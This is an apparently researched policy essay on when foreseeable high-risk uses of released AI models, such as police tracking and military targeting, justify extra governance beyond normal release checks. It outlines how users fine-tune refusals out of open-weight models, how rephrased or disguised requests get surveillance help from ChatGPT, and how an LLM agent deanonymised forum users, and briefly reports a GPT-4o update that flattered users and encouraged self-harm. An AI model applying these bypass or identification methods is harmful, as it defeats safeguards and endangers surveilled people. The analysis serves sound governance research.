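# Foreseeable High-Risk Uses as Grounds for Extra Governance of Released AI Models

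## What does it mean to release an AI model?

A developer releases an AI model when it lets people outside its own organisation use it. It can keep the model on its own computers and answer requests over the internet, or it can publish the model's files for anyone to download. Before either kind of release, developers commonly test whether the model would help criminals do things like make a nerve agent or break into a bank's network. Other harmful uses may be legal in the user's own country, such as when police search camera footage for people who went to a protest or an army has a model rank people for attack. All of these are foreseeable high-risk uses, meaning uses that a careful developer could predict before release and that could do grave harm, whether or not they are lawful or permitted. How much the developer can do about such uses after release depends heavily on which kind of release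 it chose.

### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A model stored on a disk is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model's outputs fit the examples in the training data. The weights then determine how the model responds to whatever a user types or uploads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison.

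An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People often call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* that this term usually overstates how much the developer has shared, because the training data and much of the code tend to stay private. An outsider with only the weights could not rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for governance, since the weights are what a person needs to run and change the model.

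Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. A law firm might do it to get better contract drafts. Developers also use it to train a model to refuse harmful requests. They show it examples of such requests, such as requests for bomb instructions, each followed by a refusal, until it refuses new requests of the same kind. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights. Many hosted services also use filters, which are programs separate from the weights that check the model's inputs and outputs.

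Providers also set usage policies, which are rules in terms of service, a licence or a contract on what people may use the model for. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes the usual policy as a list of forbidden kinds of content, plus the authority to punish users who generate it, for example by capping their queries or banning their accounts. These policies only partly overlap with refusals, because a policy can depend on who is asking and why, which often can't be inferred from a single request. A film editor and a secret police officer could both write, "Find every frame with a man in a red coat."

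### Six levels of release

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, set out the usual way of sorting releases in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). It has six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The table lists these levels alongside four things a developer might want to do after releasing a model.

| Level | What outsiders get | See the use | Refuse a request | Suspend an account | Withdraw the model |
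|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Yes, by its own staff | Yes | Yes, for staff | Nothing to withdraw |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | Until the weights are out | Until the weights are out | Until the weights are out | Until the weights are out |
| Hosted | An app or website | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud or API | A connection for the customer's own software | Yes, but often not the customer's own users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
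| Downloadable | The weights | No | Only by trained refusals, which users can remove | Can stop further downloads at most | Can take down its own page; copies remain |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | No | Only by trained refusals, which users can remove | No accounts to suspend | Can take down its own page; copies remain |

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Most business use of hosted models goes through an API, so the developer may know its customer but know little about the people that customer serves.

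The staged level describes a gradual release, while the other levels each describe a fixed degree of access. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks. Stability AI tried something similar with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering a hosted version first, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman also treats gating, the choice of who gets access, as a separate decision from the technical form of access. A developer can vet people who download a model just as it can vet people who open an account, but it cannot stop a vetted researcher from passing the downloaded files to a colleague.

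Fine-tuning through an API lets customers retrain a model that never leaves the provider's machines. Since 2023 it has become common enough that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as a separate step. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues for this kind of access. It concedes that customers who can fine-tune can do more harm than customers who can only send requests, but argues that the risk is still lower than that of publishing weights, because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. Thinking Machines has an interest in this argument because it sells such a service, but the argument seems right, though incomplete.

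### What a hosted developer can do

The powers in the upper rows of the table are heavily used. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them, a little over a tenth. The bans cover breaches of every kind, including use from countries the company does not serve, so their number is better evidence of how widely the company can cut off access than of how much harm it prevented.

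Developers can also withdraw a closed model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this episode to show that closed models allow such reversals. Government action can also lead to a withdrawal. In June 2026, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026), Anthropic cut off a model after the Trump administration had declared the company's most advanced models a security risk and banned access for all users outside the United States.

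Being able to see how a model is used gives its developer only limited control over the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* relays Anthropic's account of state-aligned actors and spyware vendors who used Claude to build surveillance systems in China, Iran and West Africa between January and July 2026. One subscriber used Claude to do the engineering for an entire platform. The developer of an open-weight model would have had no records from which to write such an account. But closing a subscriber's account does nothing to the software the subscriber has already built.

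### Why nobody can recall a download

Users can run a downloaded model without any contact with its developer. The files sit on their own or rented computers and keep working even if the developer objects or goes bankrupt. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's GPT-4o reversal with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month, for which no such reversal was possible. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but users would have to choose to install it, and those who liked the old behaviour would have no reason to.

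Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their pages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, and it probably is, but a determined person needs only one surviving copy. Developers also can't see who is using a released model or for what. In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) see this as a paradox, because openness about a model can leave everyone knowing less about its use.

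Users can also remove a released model's refusals, which developers add through fine-tuning, by fine-tuning it again. The user collects harmful requests, pairs each with an answer that complies, and trains the model on the pairs until it stops refusing. This takes far less data and computing power than the original training. Researchers have tried to build models that resist this procedure, but a technical update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites work that undid such protections with fewer than 100 examples. Users can also download a model that someone else has already altered, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Even fine-tuning on ordinary data for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals by accident. Filters are even faster to remove, because a user who runs the model can leave them out.

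A safeguard can last after release if the developer removes dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that this method resists hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. It suits specialised knowledge, such as how to handle a pathogen. Casper and colleagues report that it works much less well on general tendencies, and that nobody yet knows how far it can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones. Finding a person in a picture seems to be one such ability. A model that can find a lost hiker in drone photographs can also find a demonstrator in a crowd, and it is hard to imagine what training data a developer could remove to prevent only the second use.

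Cost keeps some people from running the largest released models. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of its time, took at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total, excluding the servers. Smaller models that developers derive from large ones can run on a personal computer, with some loss of quality. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the risk of misuse of the very largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This is somewhat reassuring about lone criminals but not about governments, which are among the best-resourced actors.

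### One model, two releases

Heron is an imaginary model that accepts text and images and can describe what is in a photograph. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* introduces a real downloadable model that takes images, text and audio, so a model like Heron is realistic. In this example, a police agency has several thousand hours of street-camera recordings and wants to know where one man went last Saturday. Its technicians plan to cut the recordings into still frames, send each frame to Heron with a description of the man, and plot the matches on a map.

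Suppose first that Heron's developer only hosts it. The agency needs an account, and every frame passes through the developer's computers. The developer could notice thousands of street scenes arriving with the same description attached, block the requests, and close the account. Whether it would do so depends on its policy, and two real companies treat this job differently. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits it by default. Users may not track a person without consent, and the ban covers footage already collected and monitoring in police investigations. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require law enforcement customers to obtain the company's review and approval. They also bar real-time biometric identification in public spaces, but last Saturday's recordings are not real-time, so the agency's request would presumably go to review. Anthropic may, however, sign contracts that tailor its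 restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, and OpenAI grants exceptions case by case.

The hosted developer can allow or refuse the police agency's use of the model, but it may not realize it has that decision to make. If the agency buys a search tool that a contractor built on Heron's API, the developer may see only a software company sending many images, with no sign that the police are involved.

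Now suppose the developer publishes Heron's weights instead, with the same training and the same rules. The agency's technicians download the files and run them in the police data centre. They may have a good reason to prefer this, because the sensitive footage never has to leave the building. The developer can see only that someone has downloaded the files. If Heron refuses to follow a named man from camera to camera, the technicians can fine-tune the refusal away or look for a copy from which someone else has already removed it. If a newspaper reveals the programme a year later, the developer has no account to suspend, and the agency's copy will keep working even if the developer takes down the download page.

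A few restraints remain after the upload. The licence may forbid the use, but the developer cannot monitor for breaches. If the agency rents a hosted copy of Heron from a cloud company instead of running its own, that company can monitor the agency's use and refuse requests, which the developer cannot do. The developer can decline to publish the next version. The police are also still subject to the law on police searches, which applies independently of the developer and may allow the search. The developer had to take any other measures before the upload.

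Thinking Machines' account of how it checked its open-weight model, Inkling, is an example of what developers now do before release. The company ran internal tests, fine-tuned a version to comply with harmful requests so it could see the worst case, and gave four outside organisations early access. One examined general misuse, one the treatment of vulnerable users, one weapons of mass destruction and hacking, and one whether the model might scheme against its operators. The company then concluded that Inkling would not add material risk beyond that of the open-weight models people could already download.

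None of the four assignments mentions a public authority with a lawful purpose and stored camera footage, and perhaps none should. Nobody can test a general-purpose model for every possible use, most searches through pictures are harmless, and extra review takes time that a developer could spend on likelier dangers. Yet anyone could have predicted how the police would want to use Heron, and in the downloadable case a review after release would have been too late. When does a predictable use of a model justify more than the normal release checks?

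## How does a foreseeable high-risk use differ from misuse?

Misuse usually means using a model to cause harm in violation of the law or the provider's rules. A use is foreseeable and high-risk if the developer could have expected it and it could cause grave harm, whether or not it breaks any rules. For example, a police search of street-camera footage for people who went to a protest may break neither the law nor the provider's rules. The two categories overlap, since developers can predict that criminals will want help with fraud.

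### What official definitions of misuse leave out

Two official texts define misuse by intent. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines malicious use as using something "to intentionally cause harm". The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. The latter definition is somewhat circular, but its meaning is clear from the examples, which include chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent.

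Defining misuse by intent to harm works well for fraudsters but poorly for governments. An official who orders a search of protest footage would probably describe the aim as keeping order, so the definition, read literally, may not cover the search. It does cover an army officer who has a model rank targets, because the officer intends harm, even though the law often allows that harm in war.

In practice the two texts give little attention to either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides malicious use into four topics: fake content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. State surveillance and military targeting have no section of their own. The report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves broader effects on human rights and privacy to other bodies, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.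 That is a reasonable division of labour, but a developer who based its release checks on those four topics would not test for the police search.

In its draft guidelines, the U.S. AI Safety Institute discusses states as possible makers of chemical and biological weapons, but otherwise treats government agencies mainly as partners that share information and enforce the law. It asks developers to write "threat profiles", each of which sets out a malicious task, who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how harm would follow. A developer looking for malicious tasks is unlikely to profile a government customer acting under a warrant. The guidelines also omit some unlawful uses. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not help developers prevent their models from facilitating unlawful discrimination.

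*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues that puts lethal autonomous weapons under "malicious actors and misuse". The copy of the taxonomy in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) lists "malicious surveillance" under the same heading. But the word "malicious" leaves it unclear whether the heading covers a ministry that follows its own country's law.

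### Foreseeability in law

Product safety law considers how a maker could expect people to use a product. The maker of a stepladder knows that some people will stand on the top step, even if the label warns against it. Under the European Union's general product safety rules, a product counts as safe only if it poses at most minimal risk under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. Many American courts treat a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. A maker who can predict a harm therefore has a duty to take reasonable precautions, such as a wider top step or a clearer warning, but usually has no duty to prevent every injury or to stop selling ladders.

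The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies the same idea to software. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that departs from this purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The user need not be malicious or break any law. A hospital clerk who used an appointment-scheduling tool to decide which patients were most urgent would fit the definition.

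Providers of high-risk systems will have to assess the risks of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Lawmakers have postponed these duties for a large group of such systems until December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

Since the provider writes the documents, it largely decides which uses count as misuse. CEE Legal Matters, a trade publication for lawyers, gives the hypothetical example of a company that screens CVs with Microsoft's assistant Copilot even though Microsoft's policy forbids using it to filter job applications. The company has arguably changed the system's intended purpose and may take on the legal duties of a high-risk provider without realising it. Similarly, police tracking with Heron, the imaginary model that reads photographs, is foreseeable misuse if the provider forbids it but the intended purpose if the provider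 advertises Heron to police forces as a tracking tool, though the person in the footage faces the same danger in both cases.

The Act's definition of "systemic risk" is closer to a foreseeable high-risk use. It applies to the most capable general-purpose models and includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights that can spread at scale. It does not require that anyone intend harm or break a rule.

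### Where the two come apart

The user may be a state or a company working for one. In its appendix on chemical and biological risks, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests paying particular attention to how a model could help less sophisticated actors, but a state already has engineers, money and lawyers. It also doesn't need to hide from the police, though it may hide from the provider by buying through a contractor.

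A foreseeable high-risk use may be lawful where it happens, sometimes because the user's own government wrote the law. It is also not necessarily wrong. The same search can find a protester or a kidnapper, and an army under attack needs to identify the guns firing at it. A company that refuses such work puts its own judgement above that of a public authority, which is harder to justify than banning a fraudster. Looking closely at the use before release is easier to justify than refusing it.

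Unlike misuse, a foreseeable high-risk use may have the provider's approval. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow exceptions to their ordinary rules, as their policies on police work show. Once a provider has granted an exception, its monitoring staff have no breach to look for, and the company may risk losing a large contract if it objects.

Each request in a surveillance project may look like routine technical work, such as splitting video into frames, describing clothing, removing duplicate records or sorting a table by score. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that public safety harms often result from a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. At least one task in a plot to make a nerve agent is likely to trigger a filter, but a surveillance project may include no such task, and the harm comes from combining the results.

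Finally, the people harmed usually aren't the ones using the model. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) surveyed researchers who work on systems that write text. One of the 23 respondents said that nobody is forced to use AI. Van Miltenburg replied that almost all the harms respondents had listed come from other people's use of it. A protester in the police footage has no account with Heron's provider and no contract under which to complain. He may never learn that a model picked him out, and if he does, the only office that can hear his complaint may belong to the government that ordered the search. Fraud victims often aren't users either, but they usually notice that their money is gone, and the police are supposed to help them.

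### Four users of one model

Suppose Heron's developer offers it only as a hosted service, and four users intend harm or may cause it. A fraud gang uses it to study people's family photographs and write messages in which a "daughter" asks for money. A stalker uploads a former partner's pictures to work out where she now lives. A ministry uses it to track protesters, which a public order law allows but the provider's policy does not. An army unit has a contract that lets it use Heron to rank possible targets in drone images, and an officer approves each attack.

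| User | Local law | Provider's rules | Refusals | Account bans | Identity checks | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud gang | Unlawful | Forbidden | Stop crude requests | Work until it opens new accounts | Raise its costs | Works if police can reach it |
| Stalker | Unlawful | Forbidden | Work if he reveals his aim | Work if the provider notices | May deter him, but he can pass | Works if the victim can prove it |
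| Ministry tracking protesters | Lawful | Forbidden | Rarely apply to routine steps | Work until it buys through a contractor | Reveal a direct purchase | Unlikely, since its own law allows the use |
| Army unit ranking targets | Lawful if attacks obey the laws of war | Permitted | The provider may have relaxed them | Would mean breaking off an agreed use | It passes | Possible only for unlawful attacks |

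The ordinary defences work best against the gang, but even there they sometimes fail. Models trained to decline harmful requests often comply when the user rephrases them, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes executives who transferred millions to fraudsters who used AI-generated fakes. It also notes that people and institutions often hesitate out of embarrassment to report AI-driven fraud, and prosecutors can't act on unreported crimes.

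The stalker's requests can look as harmless as the ministry's. Many people want to know where a photograph was taken, and a single lookup may not be a crime, because stalking laws commonly require repeated conduct. But he is probably acting alone, and the law favors his former partner if she goes to the police. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records a related abuse, the use of sexual deepfakes against intimate partners, and notes that users can sometimes get around a tool's safeguards or find another tool without them.

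The main obstacle for the ministry is the provider's own policy, which works only if the provider finds out who the customer is. Identity checks help much more if staff compare the customer with the forbidden uses than if they only ask whether the customer is trustworthy. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests limiting especially risky features to users with a lower risk of misuse, and a government department with verified papers could easily look like a lower-risk user.

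None of the four defences is meant to stop the army unit, because it has broken no rule. If the unit attacks a hospital that the laws of war protect, its use of the model becomes unlawful, but the contract may still permit it. A court might punish the commander, but only after the attack.

If the developer publishes Heron's weights instead, prosecution is the only one of the four defences that remains. The gang and the stalker can still go to prison, but the ministry has little to fear from its own prosecutors, so publishing the weights removes nearly every ordinary defence against the ministry.

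### Does foreseeability prove too much?

Every general-purpose tool has bad uses that its maker could predict. If predictability alone triggered extra governance, kitchen knives, spreadsheets and every capable AI model would be subject to it. One respondent to van Miltenburg's survey called the question about negative effects "ridiculous" and compared language technology to matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink, whose dangers depend on "how creative you want to get".

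Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, considered a checklist that asks researchers whether anything they create could have a military application, harm or oppress people, or be used to manipulate them. They found that the answer will typically be "yes" for research on the security of language models. The checklist therefore can't help anyone choose which of those projects to examine.

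The law rarely treats foreseeability as the whole test, and the objection is right that it cannot be. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a recent amendment to the European Union's AI Act, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The law firm Cobalt says the ban starts on 2 December 2026. A system falls under the ban if its provider intends it to make such material, or if that output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Developers may still build models with the underlying technical ability, but their safeguards must match the state of the art and allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them that don't require significant technical modification. If people do get around them, the corrections expected under the law depend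 partly on how the developer released the system, including whether the release was open-source.

This is a good answer to the objection, but only part of it applies to surveillance. A filter can often recognise a forbidden image from its content, but a map of where someone went last Saturday looks the same whether the person is a missing child or a protester. The amendment also does not stop authorities from generating abuse material under domestic legal powers, for example to investigate crimes, so even this ban depends partly on who the user is.

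Predictions of harm also vary in how useful they are to a developer. A hammer's maker can do almost nothing with the knowledge that someone might use it to hurt somebody. But a developer who knows that police forces with stored footage will want to trace people from camera to camera can identify the user, the task, how the model would help and who could suffer. These are the parts of a threat profile without the requirement of malice, and the developer can use them to design a test or write a contract term before release. Detail alone isn't enough to justify extra governance, because someone could invent an equally detailed scenario about an ordinary household object. The trigger for extra governance must also depend on factors such as how grave and how likely the harm is.

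The comparison with hammers also leaves out scale. A person with a hammer can hurt only the people within reach. Officers searching several thousand hours of footage by eye would have to choose which hours to watch, but with Heron they could search all of them.

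## Which uses should trigger extra governance?

A trigger is a fact about a model, a use or a user that requires extra governance, such as a deeper review before release or a limit on who gets access. Almost every model has some predictable bad use, so triggers have to single out the few uses that justify extra governance. The main candidates are coercive surveillance, military targeting support, autonomous weapons, and the weapons and hacking abilities that most release policies already cover.

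### The candidates

Coercive surveillance means monitoring people to punish, intimidate or control them, for example because of their politics or ethnicity. It can lead to prison, but it also harms people who are never arrested. For example, someone may stay home from a march because they expect the police to identify every face there.

Military targeting support means using a model to find, identify, rank or select people or objects for attack, even if a human gives the final order. A mistake can kill a family. The officer who approves an attack may be relying on a model's summary of reports that nobody on the team has read.

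Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a further human decision, so nobody is there to notice if a target is an ambulance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws absolute red lines against domestic mass surveillance and propaganda but treats these weapons as a more complicated case, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He worries mainly that they leave too few "fingers on the button". Firing on a crowd normally takes many soldiers, any of whom may refuse, but a single official might be able to send a swarm of armed drones to do the same. Downloadable models matter more here than hosted ones because a drone can't reach a hosted model if the enemy has jammed its radio link.

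Developers already test whether their models can help with mass-casualty weapons and hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three abilities: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI says it will not release such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

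### What a model adds at each step

Surveillance and targeting involve much the same steps. Someone collects information, identifies people or objects in it, links them to other records, scores them, and acts on the result.

| Step | In surveillance | In targeting | What a language or vision model can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Record a square; copy public posts | Gather drone images, intercepted calls and informants' reports | Writes the collection software; transcribes and translates |
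| Identify | Put a name to a face or an anonymous account | Recognise a vehicle as a rocket launcher | Describes what is in a picture; infers who wrote a text |
| Link | Connect a person to friends, a car and an address | Connect the launcher to a unit and a building | Matches mentions across records in different formats and languages |
| Score | Rank people by how likely they are to protest | Rank targets by military value | Turns free text into ratings, with reasons |
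| Act | Arrest, dismiss or refuse a passport | Attack | Drafts the alert or target file; as an agent, could send it |

Older software already does part of this, such as matching faces, without a language model. The newer models mainly help with building the system and with material that doesn't fit into a database, such as chat messages and informants' reports.

Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested how readily ChatGPT gives the second kind of help. They wrote 110 requests, half in plain language and half disguised as fiction, research or other pretexts, and read every answer themselves. Of the 110 answers, 73 gave substantive help, including 33 of the 55 answers to plain requests. ChatGPT treated requests about cameras and sensors as routine planning, and one answer specified the hardware and software for recognising faces on 500 cameras at once. In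 response to another request, it wrote code to log a Telegram group's messages, map who was connected to whom, and rank the ten most influential accounts. Hussain and Vincent chose the requests to show the range of possible answers, so the totals are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT helps ordinary users with surveillance. Turning a plan into a working network also takes much more work, though less for a government that already owns the cameras.

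There is better evidence on identifying and linking. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. They gave an AI agent with web search a description of each user, with direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours. At $4 each, a ministry could investigate 10,000 anonymous critics for $40,000.

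The test was easier than identifying people in practice, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying hard to hide. In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues measured how much the language model's reasoning helped. When they allowed only one wrong match in a hundred, searching for similar profiles found 4.4% of the true matches, and having a model reason about the best candidates raised this to 45.1%. They conclude that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly reduce the cost. That is still a large change for people who were safe only because identifying them wasn't worth an investigator's time.

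### Has policy watched the wrong weapons?

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that AI policy has focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and neglected how armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). They call the CBRN danger hypothetical and say ISTAR systems already endanger civilians' lives. Their main examples are three Israeli systems used in Gaza. They acknowledge that these are not general-purpose models but treat them as a precedent for how armies will use such models.

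They argue that this focus has produced the wrong controls. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model had passed the higher threshold when they wrote, so the order did not cover the models that armies were adopting. They also argue that computing power is a poor measure of ability, and that a small model built for one military task may do it better than a large general one.

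Limits on publishing weights don't satisfy them either. An attacker who can only send requests to a hosted model can still test whether a given record was in its training data, extract some of that data, or train a copy on the model's answers. Those attacks are real, but this part of the argument goes too far, because a partial copy is worth less than the original file and a hosted provider can still close the attacker's account.

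Their most distinctive claim is that commercial models connect advertising data to an army's target list. Developers train these models on information about ordinary people, scraped from the web or bought from data brokers, and the same information is useful for intelligence work. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that US restrictions on selling bulk personal data to hostile countries do not cover models trained on such data. They also distrust attempts to make a finished model forget a person, since research has shown that an attacker may be able to reconstruct the deleted record from how the model changed.

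They therefore want policymakers to treat personal data in training sets as a national security risk, consider removing it, and extend limits on the flow of personal data to the models trained on it. They also want governments to consider keeping military systems separate from commercial models, mainly because nobody can trace all the data and labour that go into a commercial model, so an enemy could plant a hidden flaw in it. A military-only model would need a traceable supply chain, and they concede it could still be inaccurate and leak data. Finally, they propose limits on what governments may collect through brokers, because an agency can otherwise buy information it would need a warrant to demand.

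The diagnosis is stronger than the remedies. No one can tell from a count of computing operations who will use a model or on whom. But removing personal data from training would not have stopped Lermen and colleagues' agent, which searched the live web, and it would not stop a police force that gives Heron its own footage and a description of the man it wants. It would mainly stop a model from reproducing personal details it learned in training. Separate military models could protect an army from tampering and keep commercial developers out of targeting, but then no commercial developer's usage policy would apply to targeting, and police use would be unaffected.

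A similar dispute arose in Europe over the code of practice that helps developers comply with the AI Act. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) complained that an early draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to rights for which there was already evidence. A later draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter CDT signed with other groups, answers three arguments for that change. One was that companies could keep their existing safety frameworks. The letter replies that only one of those frameworks made a meaningful attempt to cover human rights and child abuse material. Another was that a risk is systemic only if it comes from a model's most advanced abilities. The letter replies that wide reach can be enough, a point European lawmakers also made in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*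 (2025).

The third argument was that harm to rights comes from the finished system, so the company that builds the system should assess it. This is the most persuasive of the three when applied to surveillance, because the danger of Heron depends on which cameras and records the police connect to it. Yet if the developer publishes the weights, the police may build the system themselves, and the developer's last chance to assess anything is before the upload. Under the finished code, every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider fundamental rights and privacy when they look for other risks, but surveillance and targeting are not among the four.

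### The case for putting mass-casualty weapons first

The fact that a harm is hypothetical is a weak reason to give it less attention. An engineered disease could kill millions, and safeguards adopted after the first outbreak would come too late for most of them. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could already see that AI might one day produce such weapons, but it was less clear how to test for the danger. OpenAI argues that harms may need significant safeguards even if they have never happened. Hacking with AI is no longer hypothetical. Hussain and Vincent cite a reported campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool to break into Mexican government systems and take data on more than 100 million people.

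The standard safeguards also work better against chemical and biological weapons. Hardly any honest user needs instructions for a nerve agent, so refusing to give them does little harm. But if Heron refused to describe a man in a red coat, it would be less useful to film editors, insurers and blind people. A model's help also makes the biggest difference to people who lack expertise, whereas an interior ministry that wants surveillance tools can hire engineers. An hour spent guarding against bioweapons before release therefore probably prevents more expected harm than an hour spent guarding against surveillance.

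This is a good argument about what to do first, but it does not show that a developer should do nothing else. Large developers have the resources to study several dangers at once, and a first look at a neglected danger may reveal more than another round of tests on a familiar one.

### Six tests and three cases

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Its framework doesn't include surveillance, but surveillance meets some of these criteria at least partly. The risk is plausible, and Lermen and colleagues have measured one part of it. "Net new" means that nobody could achieve the same outcome with the tools of 2021 at the same scale or cost, and identifying anonymous strangers for four dollars each arguably qualifies.

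Surveillance mainly fails the severity test. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so jailing a thousand people for their opinions would not qualify. The last test is harder to judge. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that some gradual harms may be impossible to stop once they have begun. Its example is mass persuasion, because people persuaded by a model might not want to stop it. Surveillance has a similar problem, because a repressive government looks first for the people who would campaign against it.

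Fairer tests would cover how severe the harm is, how many people it could reach, whether anyone can reverse it, how much this particular model contributes, how likely the harm is, and whether victims have a remedy. The table applies these tests to three cases: police matching every face on a city's cameras against a watchlist, a model summarising intelligence reports for a team that chooses targets, and police searching one afternoon of railway station footage for a missing ten-year-old.

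| Test | City-wide face search | Summaries for a targeting team | Missing-persons search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Wrongful arrest, or prison for protesting | Death | Usually no worse than a mistaken stop |
| Scale | Everyone who passes a camera | Everyone near a chosen target | One person sought, though the search scans many faces |
| Reversibility | Police can free a prisoner, but people may stay afraid | None for those killed | Mostly reversible |
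| Model's contribution | Small if other software matches the faces; larger if the model links the matches to other records | Large, because it shapes what the team reads | Moderate, because it saves hours of viewing |
| Likelihood of harm | High if no court or regulator limits the list | Hard to estimate from outside, but errors are certain over many reports | Low if the search ends when police find the child |
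| Remedy | Weak if the search is secret | None for the dead, little for relatives | Fairly good, since the search leaves a case file |

In the city-wide search, even a small error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose the cameras record a million passing faces a day, ten of which belong to people on the watchlist, and the software wrongly flags one face in 10,000. Officers would receive about 100 false alarms a day and at most ten correct ones. The station search covers far fewer faces, and an officer who gets a false match can usually see at once that it is the wrong child.

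The targeting summaries look the most like office work but have the gravest consequences. One report among 200 might mention that a family has moved back into a building. If the model leaves that out, the officer who approves the attack has no reason to look for it.

OpenAI excludes any risk that fails even one of its tests, which suits a short list of catastrophes but would exclude too much here. Averaging the six scores would be no better, because a use that kills a few people each time could score low on scale and avoid extra governance. A better rule is to require grave harm and a real contribution from the model, then use the other four tests to decide how much extra governance to apply. Under that rule, the targeting summaries clearly qualify. The city-wide search qualifies if the model does more than a minor task such as writing the user manual. The station search does not qualify,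 even though it may use the same cameras and model.

### Objections to the new triggers

Surveillance also protects people. The child's parents would want the police to use the best tool available, and a three-week review would do them more harm than good. This is a strong objection to reviewing each search, but a much weaker one to reviewing the system before the police start using it. That review could approve searches for missing people in advance, with limits on how long each may run and who may see the result. These searches would still need some care, because a violent husband may report his wife missing to find her.

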